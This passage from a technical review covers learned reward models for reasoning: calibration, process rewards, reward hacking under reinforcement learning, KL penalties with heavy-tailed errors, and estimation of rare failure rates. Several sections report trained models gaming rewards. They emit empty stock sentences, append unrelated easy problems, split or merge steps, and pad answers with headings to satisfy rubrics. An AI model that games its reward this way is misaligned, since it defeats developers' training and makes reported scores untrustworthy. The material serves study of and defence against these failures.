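For C = 99%, this gives 2 attempts at p = 90%, 7 at p = 50% and 31 at p = 14%. Park and colleagues estimated p before the model wrote anything and allowed up to 64 attempts. The original scores were so high that the rule allotted barely more than one attempt per question. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH500 was then 75.7%, against 86.4% when the PRM selected the best of 64 attempts. With the corrected 10% quantile, accuracy reached 85.7% using 31% as many attempts. On AIME, the same rule used 96% as many attempts but scored 18.0%, against 26.7% for the full 64. The difference is about five problems out of 60, so it may be mostly chance.

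### Scores that come with an uncertainty

BetaPRM, the model that Li and colleagues introduced, outputs a Beta distribution instead of a single score. The distribution has a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which determines its width:

standard deviation = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

The example of three successes in eight gives a distribution with a mean of 0.40, a concentration of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With the same mean and a concentration of 100, the standard deviation would be 0.05.

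Training maximizes the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count. With a mean of 0.40 and 16 continuations, the expected count is 6.4. If 12 continuations succeed, the count is 2.7 standard deviations above the expected count at a concentration of 100, but only 1.9 at 10. BetaPRM therefore does better on the training objective when it gives a low concentration to prefixes whose success it can't predict well.

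Li and colleagues add a penalty of |μ − K/N| × κ, which lowers the concentration κ when the predicted mean μ disagrees with the label K/N. Sampling noise makes K/N differ from μ even when μ is exactly right, so the penalty also widens the distribution for accurate predictions. The width is therefore more useful for comparing prefixes than as a literal margin of error.

Researchers trained BetaPRM and a standard process reward model (PRM) on the same labels, which were based on 16 continuations per prefix, starting from each of four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each PRM chose one of 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems with images. BetaPRM's choices were more accurate by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the starting model, when averaged over four test sets. With InternVL2.5-8B as the starting model, average accuracy was 28.7% for a single attempt, 33.3%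 with the standard PRM and 36.7% with BetaPRM. BetaPRM's selection rule also subtracted a penalty for uncertain steps, so the gain comes from both better scores and a different way of using them. The two PRMs were about equally good at detecting wrong steps.

A system can also use the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling. Li and colleagues put a margin around each solution's score based on its uncertainty, and stopped when the best solution's lower limit exceeded every other solution's upper limit. Otherwise, the system picked a competing solution, cut it at a weak or uncertain step and generated new endings. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2 points. When they used a standard PRM and estimated the uncertainty from its score μ alone, as √(μ(1 − μ)), accuracy was lower on all four test sets.

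BetaPRM's uncertainty does not account for a change in the model that finishes the solution. Qiao and colleagues try to address this by taking a weighted average of several PRMs' scores. A small network gives more weight to the PRMs it predicts will be reliable for the prefix, and a further adjustment multiplies each weight by exp(−score/β), which favours lower scores. With equal starting weights and β = 0.5, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 average 0.55 instead of 0.60. But the average can never be lower than the lowest score. If all the PRMs learned from the same strong model's successes and all give 0.8, the result is still 0.8, even if a weaker model would succeed only 30% of the time.

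### Sparse, interval and dense rewards

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward without checking answers directly or labelling steps. They collected expert solutions from people or strong models and trained a classifier, called a critic, to recognize good reasoning. The positive examples were the expert solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reached the same answer. The negative examples were the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberate errors. The reward is the critic's log-odds that the text belongs to the positive group.

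The critic was trained on only the final token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The experiments used three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MedReason (medical exam questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects).

| Dataset and model | AUROC: sparse | Interval | Dense | ECE: sparse | Interval | Dense |
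|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.452 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.759 | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 0.841 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.068 | 0.135 | 0.073 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.768 | 0.710 | 0.704 | 0.158 | 0.097 | 0.155 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 0.822 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.109 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.081 |
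| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.602 | 0.172 | 0.356 | 0.413 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 0.687 | 0.708 | 0.602 | 0.098 | 0.397 | 0.509 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 0.868 | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.099 | 0.215 | 0.186 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the dense reward ranked answers slightly better than the others, but its ECE was more than five times as high. On MedReason, however, dense rewards had no higher ECE than sparse rewards for any of the three models, and for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K the two were nearly equal.

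Part of the difference may come from which answers each reward scored. Fanconi and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 85.8% with the sparse reward and 38.4% with the dense one. They do not specify which answers the calibration figures cover. If each reward scored its own policy's answers, an average score of about 84% would be nearly right for the sparse run and 45 points too high for the dense one. This explanation fits the GSM8K and MedReason results, where ECE stayed about the same or improved whenever the two policies had similar accuracy. It does not explain the MMLU-Pro results, where dense and sparse accuracy differed by less than 6 points but the dense ECE was much higher for all three models, and the ranking was worse too.

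A reward can rank well and still be miscalibrated because its training examples contain a different share of correct answers from the answers it later scores. Fanconi and colleagues trained the critic on balanced batches of positive and negative examples. A response that fits both groups equally well then gets a score of 50%. If only 20% of the policy's answers are correct, such a response actually has a 20% chance of being correct. In general,

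true odds = score odds × (odds of a correct answer in use / odds in training)

This correction multiplies every response's odds by the same number, so it changes the calibration and leaves the ranking as it was.

In another experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B and interval rewards on GSM8K, the changes that improved ranking made calibration worse. When every expert solution counted as positive and every policy solution as negative, AUROC was 0.62 and ECE was 0.08. Grouping the policy's solutions by their answers raised AUROC to 0.77 and ECE to 0.22. Also adding deliberate errors to the training data raised AUROC to 0.85 and ECE to 0.31.

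Step-level scores can also help find errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the largest drop in the dense reward. The drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, at least 36 percentage points above chance. The interval reward located up to 86% of the errors to within seven tokens, but chance alone would have located 56% for that model.

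### When ranking is enough

Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires only that the scores rank them correctly. The same is true of beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and picked the one with the highest reward. With the dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%, their largest gain, even though the reward's ECE was 0.452.

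An AUROC that pools answers from different questions can overstate how well a reward helps choose between answers to the same question. Suppose a reward gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question, where 90% of answers are right, and 0.1 to every answer to a hard question, where 10% are right. With equal numbers of answers to each, the pooled AUROC is 0.90 and the ECE is zero, but the reward can't help choose between two answers to the same question because it scores them equally. To test whether a reward can help with that choice, an evaluator should measure how well it ranks answers within each question.

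Calibration matters once a decision depends on the size of a score. A hospital that sends the least certain answers to a doctor has to compare scores across questions. Scores must be roughly accurate if a system stops sampling when one reaches 95% or abandons a solution when one falls below 10%. A developer can correct for a constant overestimate by moving the threshold, but the errors in Park and colleagues' tests varied with the model and the difficulty of the problem.

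### Preference rewards and confident wording

The reward models that developers use for helpfulness usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person or a model preferred one to the other. A common formula is

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of two responses to the same request. Adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, so training does not fix their overall level, and that level can differ from one request to the next. Converting such a reward into a percentage can give almost any number. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its average score was 90% on answers of which 47% were correct.

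Preference rewards can also favour answers that sound certain. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024), cited by Agnihotri and Kapoor, reported that reward models gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. This bias is a more serious fault than an equal error in every score, because it can change which of two responses to the same question ranks higher, and subtracting a constant from every score would not correct it.

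### A calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose a judge whose score is a probability that an answer is correct. They work at FuturixAI, the company that built it from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The judge reads a problem and a response, without the reference answer, and gives probabilities to the options "correct" and "incorrect". They ask with the options in both orders and average the results, because language models tend to favour particular positions. They then adjust the probability:

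adjusted log-odds = 1.036 × original log-odds − 0.556

For example, this turns 80% into 71%. They chose the two numbers using 1,024 labelled answers that four other language models gave to MATH problems, and kept the numbers fixed while the judge provided the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO.

On the 25,600 answers that this policy produced in training, the judge had an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.956. A judge made from the same Qwen model and calibrated in the same way, but without FuturixAI's additional training, had an ECE of 0.141 and an AUROC of 0.943. The judge with the additional training also ranked answers to the same question better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it scored that answer highest 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the other judge and 12.5% by chance. These results come from one training run per judge, with one small policy, on mathematics.

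The probabilities were less reliable on harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the average probability was 28% but only 17% of answers were correct, and ECE rose to 0.11. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the fixed adjustment, and the odds formula above supports that explanation. About 36% of the calibration answers were correct. If the only change on the hard problems were the drop in that share to 17%, a score of 50% would correspond to a true chance of about 27%. The formula also explains why the judge's probabilities were slightly too low in the main run, where correct answers were more common than in the calibration data.

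The judge can also score individual steps. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, it had an ECE of 0.011 after calibration with 100 labelled solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that badly overestimated success on AIME, had an ECE of 0.012 after the same procedure. Estimates of step correctness are probably easier to calibrate than estimates of eventual success, because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution.

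On programming problems, the judge had an ECE of 0.142 after the adjustment fitted to mathematics. Only 74% of the answers it had given more than a 90% chance of being correct before the adjustment were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this overconfidence to the judge reading code without running it, so that it can miss an unusual input on which the program fails. Refitting the adjustment's two numbers on 100 labelled programming answers lowered ECE to 0.090.

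## What happens when models are trained against learned rewards

The accuracy of a learned reward depends on which responses it scores, and training changes those responses. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem many times, and the reward model correctly accepts 2% of the responses, correctly rejects 97%, and wrongly accepts 1%. Its accuracy is 99%. Training makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, until the reward model accepts nearly everything. If correct and wrong accepted responses keep their proportions, about two-thirds of the responses are now correct, and the same reward model's accuracy has fallen to about 67%.

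When a model never solves a problem, training can reinforce only wrong responses that the reward model scores too highly. An exact answer check would give every response 0, so the group would contribute nothing to training. A learned reward model nearly always gives the responses slightly different scores, and GRPO enlarges the differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four wrong responses score 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the first gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as one correct response and three wrong ones would get under an exact check.

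Errors that raise the reward on many questions also spread faster than correct solutions. A correct solution to a geometry problem mostly helps with similar problems, while a phrase that raises the score of any response earns extra reward in every batch.

### High process rewards with almost no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO. The only reward was the score from a process reward model (PRM), and they used the known answers to track accuracy. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30.

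In a second run, Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that overestimated success on AIME in the tests by Park and colleagues. Reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. By then the model answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest score of any step in the response, and this response contained no mathematics and so no mathematical errors to lower its score.

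The model trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much of its reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, because accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero.

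Tests on ordinary solutions gave little warning of this. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased existing solutions, the score from a larger Skywork PRM fell by an average of 0.02 and the score from the Qwen PRM by 0.01. They also searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. The search raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but failed on the Qwen PRM, whose average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen PRM's resistance to this search did not carry over to training, where reinforcement learning drove its reward to the maximum with a single empty sentence.

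These runs were an unusually severe test. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solves almost no AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. With easier problems or a stronger model, more correct solutions would compete for reinforcement with the wrong ones that the reward model scored highly.

### Adding up rewards over the steps

The way a training program combines a PRM's scores can also cause problems. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows what this did to one nine-step response, in which the first three steps only planned a solution and the other six carried it out. The last row gives the credit under the paper's alternative, min-form credit assignment.

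| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the PRM | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit, sum form | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit, min form | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum form, all three planning steps get positive credit and all six solution steps get negative credit, including the two that the PRM scored highly. Training on such responses produces a model that plans but never solves anything. The sum form also lets credit grow with the number of steps. Under the min form, the lowest score in the response, here −0.70, becomes the credit for that step and every step before it, and later steps get no credit. A response can earn a high reward only if its worst step scores well. The training program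 used a smooth approximation of this rule.

Cheng and colleagues trained the PRM on human labels, and it slightly exceeded the best previous score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum form, training collapsed at step 25, whether they used the PRM alone or added answer checks on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before this training.

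With the min form and the PRM alone, the best saved version reached 49.3%, against 48.3% for training with answer checks alone. Training also took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But around training step 270, the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each solution step using only the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect whether the solution ends there.

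Adding answer checks on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept the min-form run stable, and its best version averaged 53.3%. Most of its lead over training with answer checks alone comes from one set of 40 competition problems, of which it solved 33 and the model trained with answer checks alone solved 24. Without that set, the combination averages about 46% and answer checks alone about 45%. The combination also led by about 3 and 4 points with two other starting models, so it probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

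Answer checks did not prevent every collapse. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both answer checks and process rewards, after doubling the weight of the process rewards, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365. They blame long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct. Repetition had been common among wrong responses for some time without causing a collapse. At step 361 it first appeared among responses marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

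One attempted fix gave a reward of 0 to responses that a repetition measure flagged, but the model then repeated itself in ways that the measure missed. The PRM's training data contained nothing like this repetition, and the PRM did not penalize it. Doubling the process rewards may have contributed to the collapse, but an error in the checked reward seems to have been the immediate cause.

### Splitting and merging steps

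When a reward depends on the number of steps, a model can raise it by splitting the same solution into more or fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they subtracted an average step reward from every step. Responses with more steps lost more reward, and the model ended up writing a single, extremely long step.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found the same problem in both directions. Their PRM had 14 billion parameters and wrote out a judgement of each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. In one experiment, the reward for a solution with n steps, of which the PRM marked k as correct, was

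reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, began to split simple operations such as additions into several steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 at step 270. If two steps are wrong each time, this raises k/n from 89% to 95% and the reward by only 0.02. But if every response in a group gets the same verdict, GRPO scales such small differences up to full-sized advantages.

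Another version gave each step a reward of 1/n if it was correct and −1/n if it was wrong, where n was the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one correct step earned 1 for that step, so the model put everything into one step. A penalty based on the number of steps can counter both tricks.

The most damaging exploit emerged when the reward came only from the PRM's final verdict, without step rewards. The model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding a response only if it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer.

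With these constraints, training on the PRM's verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9% for training on known answers. The advantage was about the same when accuracy was averaged over 16 attempts per problem (45% against 41%), so it does not depend on a few lucky answers. The PRM's written explanations seem to matter, since a version that judged steps without explaining reached only 44.1%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the PRM was twice the size of the model it trained and had learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, so it could pass on knowledge that an answer check does not contain.

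### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

Reward hacking is harder to detect when the reward comes from a rubric, because there are no known answers to check the reward against. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) handled this by using two judges. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with an average of about 30 criteria each. GPT-4o mini judged whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, which has rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token, which makes it too expensive to grade every response in training.

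At first both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score on the same questions climbed to 72%. The reward on the training questions reached about 98%. In a second experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

By step 600, the training judge marked 87.7% of the medical criteria as met, but the stronger judge disagreed on nearly half of those. The reverse disagreement occurred on only 2.5% of all criteria. In the science run, responses late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Headings and lists can satisfy a criterion like "well organized" without adding information.

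The stronger judge can also make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues rely on the two scores moving in opposite directions. If the stronger judge were only too strict, its score would be lower throughout but would not fall while answers improved. The score could fall if the judge specifically penalized the trained model's new style, and the experiment cannot entirely rule this out.

The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all responses in a group, so the rewards stay comparable. A closing summary that satisfies one criterion earns extra reward only when that criterion remains, while an answer that is better in many respects keeps most of its advantage. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

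| Training | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline, but in the science run with half the criteria dropped, the score still fell 16 points from its peak. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who can occasionally use a stronger judge for grading could get nearly the same benefit without dropout by stopping training near the peak.

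Part of the remaining problem is that the rubrics repeat themselves. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tested removing similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both subjects.

These gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. Two medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same 50% dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between these identical set-ups is larger than the 8-billion-parameter model's 1.9-point medical gain. The 7-point gain on science is more convincing.

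### Rewarding a model's own certainty

A developer without reference answers or a separate reward model can reward agreement among a model's own answers. The training program samples several answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times each. On 70 of them it gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time. If the program samples enough answers to each question for the model's most likely answer to win the vote, training pushes that answer's probability towards 100%.

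| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 54% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between samples | 60% | 100% |

Single-response accuracy rises by 16 points, but only because the model now gives its former majority answer every time. A user who already took a majority vote gains nothing. When confidence is measured by agreement between samples, the model was 10 points underconfident before training and is now 30 points overconfident. On 30 questions it always gives the same wrong answer, so more sampling will not reveal the error.

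Training on certainty raises confidence even more directly, because the reward is a measure of confidence. Zhao and colleagues' method, described earlier, rewards sharply peaked next-token probabilities. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with two similar ones, the negative entropy of the next-token probabilities (entropy is low when most of the probability is on a few tokens) and the average log-probability of the chosen tokens. It proves that maximizing the average log-probability is the same as minimizing the model's entropy, and that the other two rewards also lower entropy under simplifying assumptions about how the model updates.

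In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. In some runs the responses suddenly became much shorter and training collapsed. They attribute most of the early gain to better instruction-following, with only a small improvement in reasoning. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, became less frequent as training continued. Rewarding certainty discourages these words because a model usually has several plausible next tokens at the points where they occur. Models that had already received instruction training gained little, probably because their entropy was low from the start. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving throughout training.

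Rahman and colleagues found a later collapse with both kinds of reward. Training on a majority vote of 16 solutions at first did about as well as training on known answers, but it collapsed after about 150 steps, when the model had learned to give identical wrong answers. Once all the responses agree, even a wrong answer earns full reward. With Zhao and colleagues' certainty reward, accuracy also collapsed after about 150 steps, while the reward kept rising. Majority voting was much more useful for producing fixed training data. ScalePRM took its labels from votes among 16 judgements of each solution, collected before reinforcement learning began, so the model being trained could not change them.

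### Heavy-tailed errors and the penalty for change

Developers often try to limit reward hacking by penalizing the policy for moving away from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(response) × ln(P(response) / Q(response))

Here P is the trained policy and Q is the base model. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. The idea is that the reward model should stay accurate as long as the policy's responses resemble the base model's.

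*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail when the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the mean of these rewards is finite, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, there is a policy that exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

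For example, suppose errors in the reward give the base model's rewards R the tail

P(R above t) = t⁻², for t of at least 1

The mean reward is then 2, and one response in 10¹² scores above a million. Now change the policy so that 0.1% of its responses come from that extreme group. This multiplies the group's probability by 10⁹, and the KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(10⁹) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02

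Moving one response in a thousand to scores above a million raises the mean reward by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The rise is about 2,000 if those high-scoring responses keep their relative frequencies, because their average score is two million. The other 99.9% of responses are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes unless the extreme responses are extraordinarily good or bad. A stricter limit on KL does not prevent this, because moving one response in a million to scores above a billion also adds at least 1,000, at a KL of about 0.00003.

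With a light tail, such extreme responses are too improbable for this to work. If P(R above t) is e⁻ᵗ, moving 0.1% of responses to scores above a million takes a KL of about 1,000. At a KL of 0.02, no policy can raise the mean reward by more than about 0.21. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when tails are light, the error is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true quality. They acknowledge that the independence assumption probably does not hold in practice.

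The heavy-tail theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training would find it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training sampled about 5 million responses, so a response that started with a probability of 10⁻¹² would almost certainly never have appeared unless rewards for intermediate responses had first made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow than that the KL divergence would shrink towards zero.

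One paper tested two reward models trained on preferences, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. It scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. It also searched for high-scoring sequences. The results were consistent with light-tailed rewards, although one plot for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. The best sequence from the search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the reward errors are also light-tailed.

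A bounded reward rules out this problem, since it can never reach a million. If a reward always lies between 0 and 1, a KL of 0.02 over whole responses can change its mean by at most 0.1. PRM scores and rubric percentages usually have fixed limits, but the policies in the runs described above still exploited them, because they moved far enough from the base model for ordinary errors to dominate. Cheng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001.

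### How often training collapses

These experiments show that collapse can happen in several ways, but none measures how often it happens across many runs with the same settings. Cheng and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred in every min-form run with the PRM alone. They used three starting models but do not say how many runs this includes. If half of all such runs led to reward hacking, a set of three runs would still all do so one time in eight. Tiwari and colleagues describe one run with each PRM. A developer therefore cannot use these results to estimate the chance that a new run will collapse, especially with a larger model or a different reward.

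Any such estimate would also have to specify how long training lasts, because the main PRM-only run by Cheng and colleagues would have counted as stable at step 250 but as a failure by step 300.

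## Estimating the frequency of rare failures

The frequency of the collapses described above is hard to estimate because each set-up had only a few training runs. Testing a finished model repeatedly takes much less compute than repeating its training, but its worst failures may be so rare that no practical test contains one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, even a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

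### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. The test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million queries a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

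Even a failure rate of one in a million is not negligible. Over a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. After k failures, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√k, so a precision of 10% requires about 100 failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate that a one-in-a-billion event requires about 10¹¹ responses.

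Small tests also can't compare two models that both fail rarely. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example with Qwen3-8B before and after training meant to make its code more secure. Two thousand responses from each version typically contained no failures, so the upper bound on both failure rates was 0.15%, and the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand responses to show that it had. A published failure rate of 0.0%, such as one the paper cites from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, therefore means little without the number of trials.

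The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 trials are 30 responses to each of 100 prompts, the evaluator has tested only 100 prompts. Prompts that make the model fail every time could still make up almost 3% of real use.

### Unusual inputs and unusual outputs

A model's overall failure rate is an average over the prompts it receives:

failure rate = Σ P(prompt) × P(failure | prompt)

A model that fails once in a million responses on any ordinary prompt has the same overall failure rate as one that fails every time on one prompt in a million. Sampling the same thousand prompts repeatedly would eventually reveal the first model's failures but almost certainly not the second's. An evaluator who wants only the overall rate should therefore spread the budget over as many prompts as possible. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly helps to show which prompts are risky.

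*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies small models that always give their most likely output, so a rare output can only come from an unusual input.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied unusual outputs to a fixed input. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised to get past the models' safety training. Another model judged whether the responses were harmful. The first column below shows how many requests got a harmful response under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. The second shows how many got at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples.

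| Model | One greedy response | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages count requests that drew at least one harmful response, so they do not mean that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 74% of the time. If a model fails on a request once in 10,000 responses on average, that request has a 63% chance of counting as a failure in the second column. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

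### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare failures easier to observe. The evaluator draws responses from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Write p(y) for the original model's probability of response y, q(y) for the copy's, and h(y) for a mark that is 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) does not change the failure rate:

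failure rate = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The second sum is an average over responses from the copy, in which each failure counts with a weight of p(y)/q(y). With N responses from the copy, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(y) × p(y) / q(y)

This is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every failure that the original can. In the invented example below, a model has two kinds of failure, and failures of the same kind have the same weight.

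| Kind of failure | Rate in original | Rate in copy | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 100 | 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.002% |
| B | 0.008% | 8% | 0.001 | 80 | 80 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.008% |

The contributions add up to 0.01%, the original's true failure rate. A thousand samples from the original would usually contain no failures at all.

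The precision depends on how often the copy fails and on how well its failures match the original's. Yang and colleagues derive a formula that can be written as

(relative standard error)² = (1 − r + D) / (N × r)

Here r is the copy's failure rate, and D measures how much the mix of failures in the copy differs from the mix in the original, with zero meaning the proportions are the same. In the example, r is 0.18 and D is 0.51, so 1,000 samples give a relative standard error of about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 1.35 million responses for the same precision.

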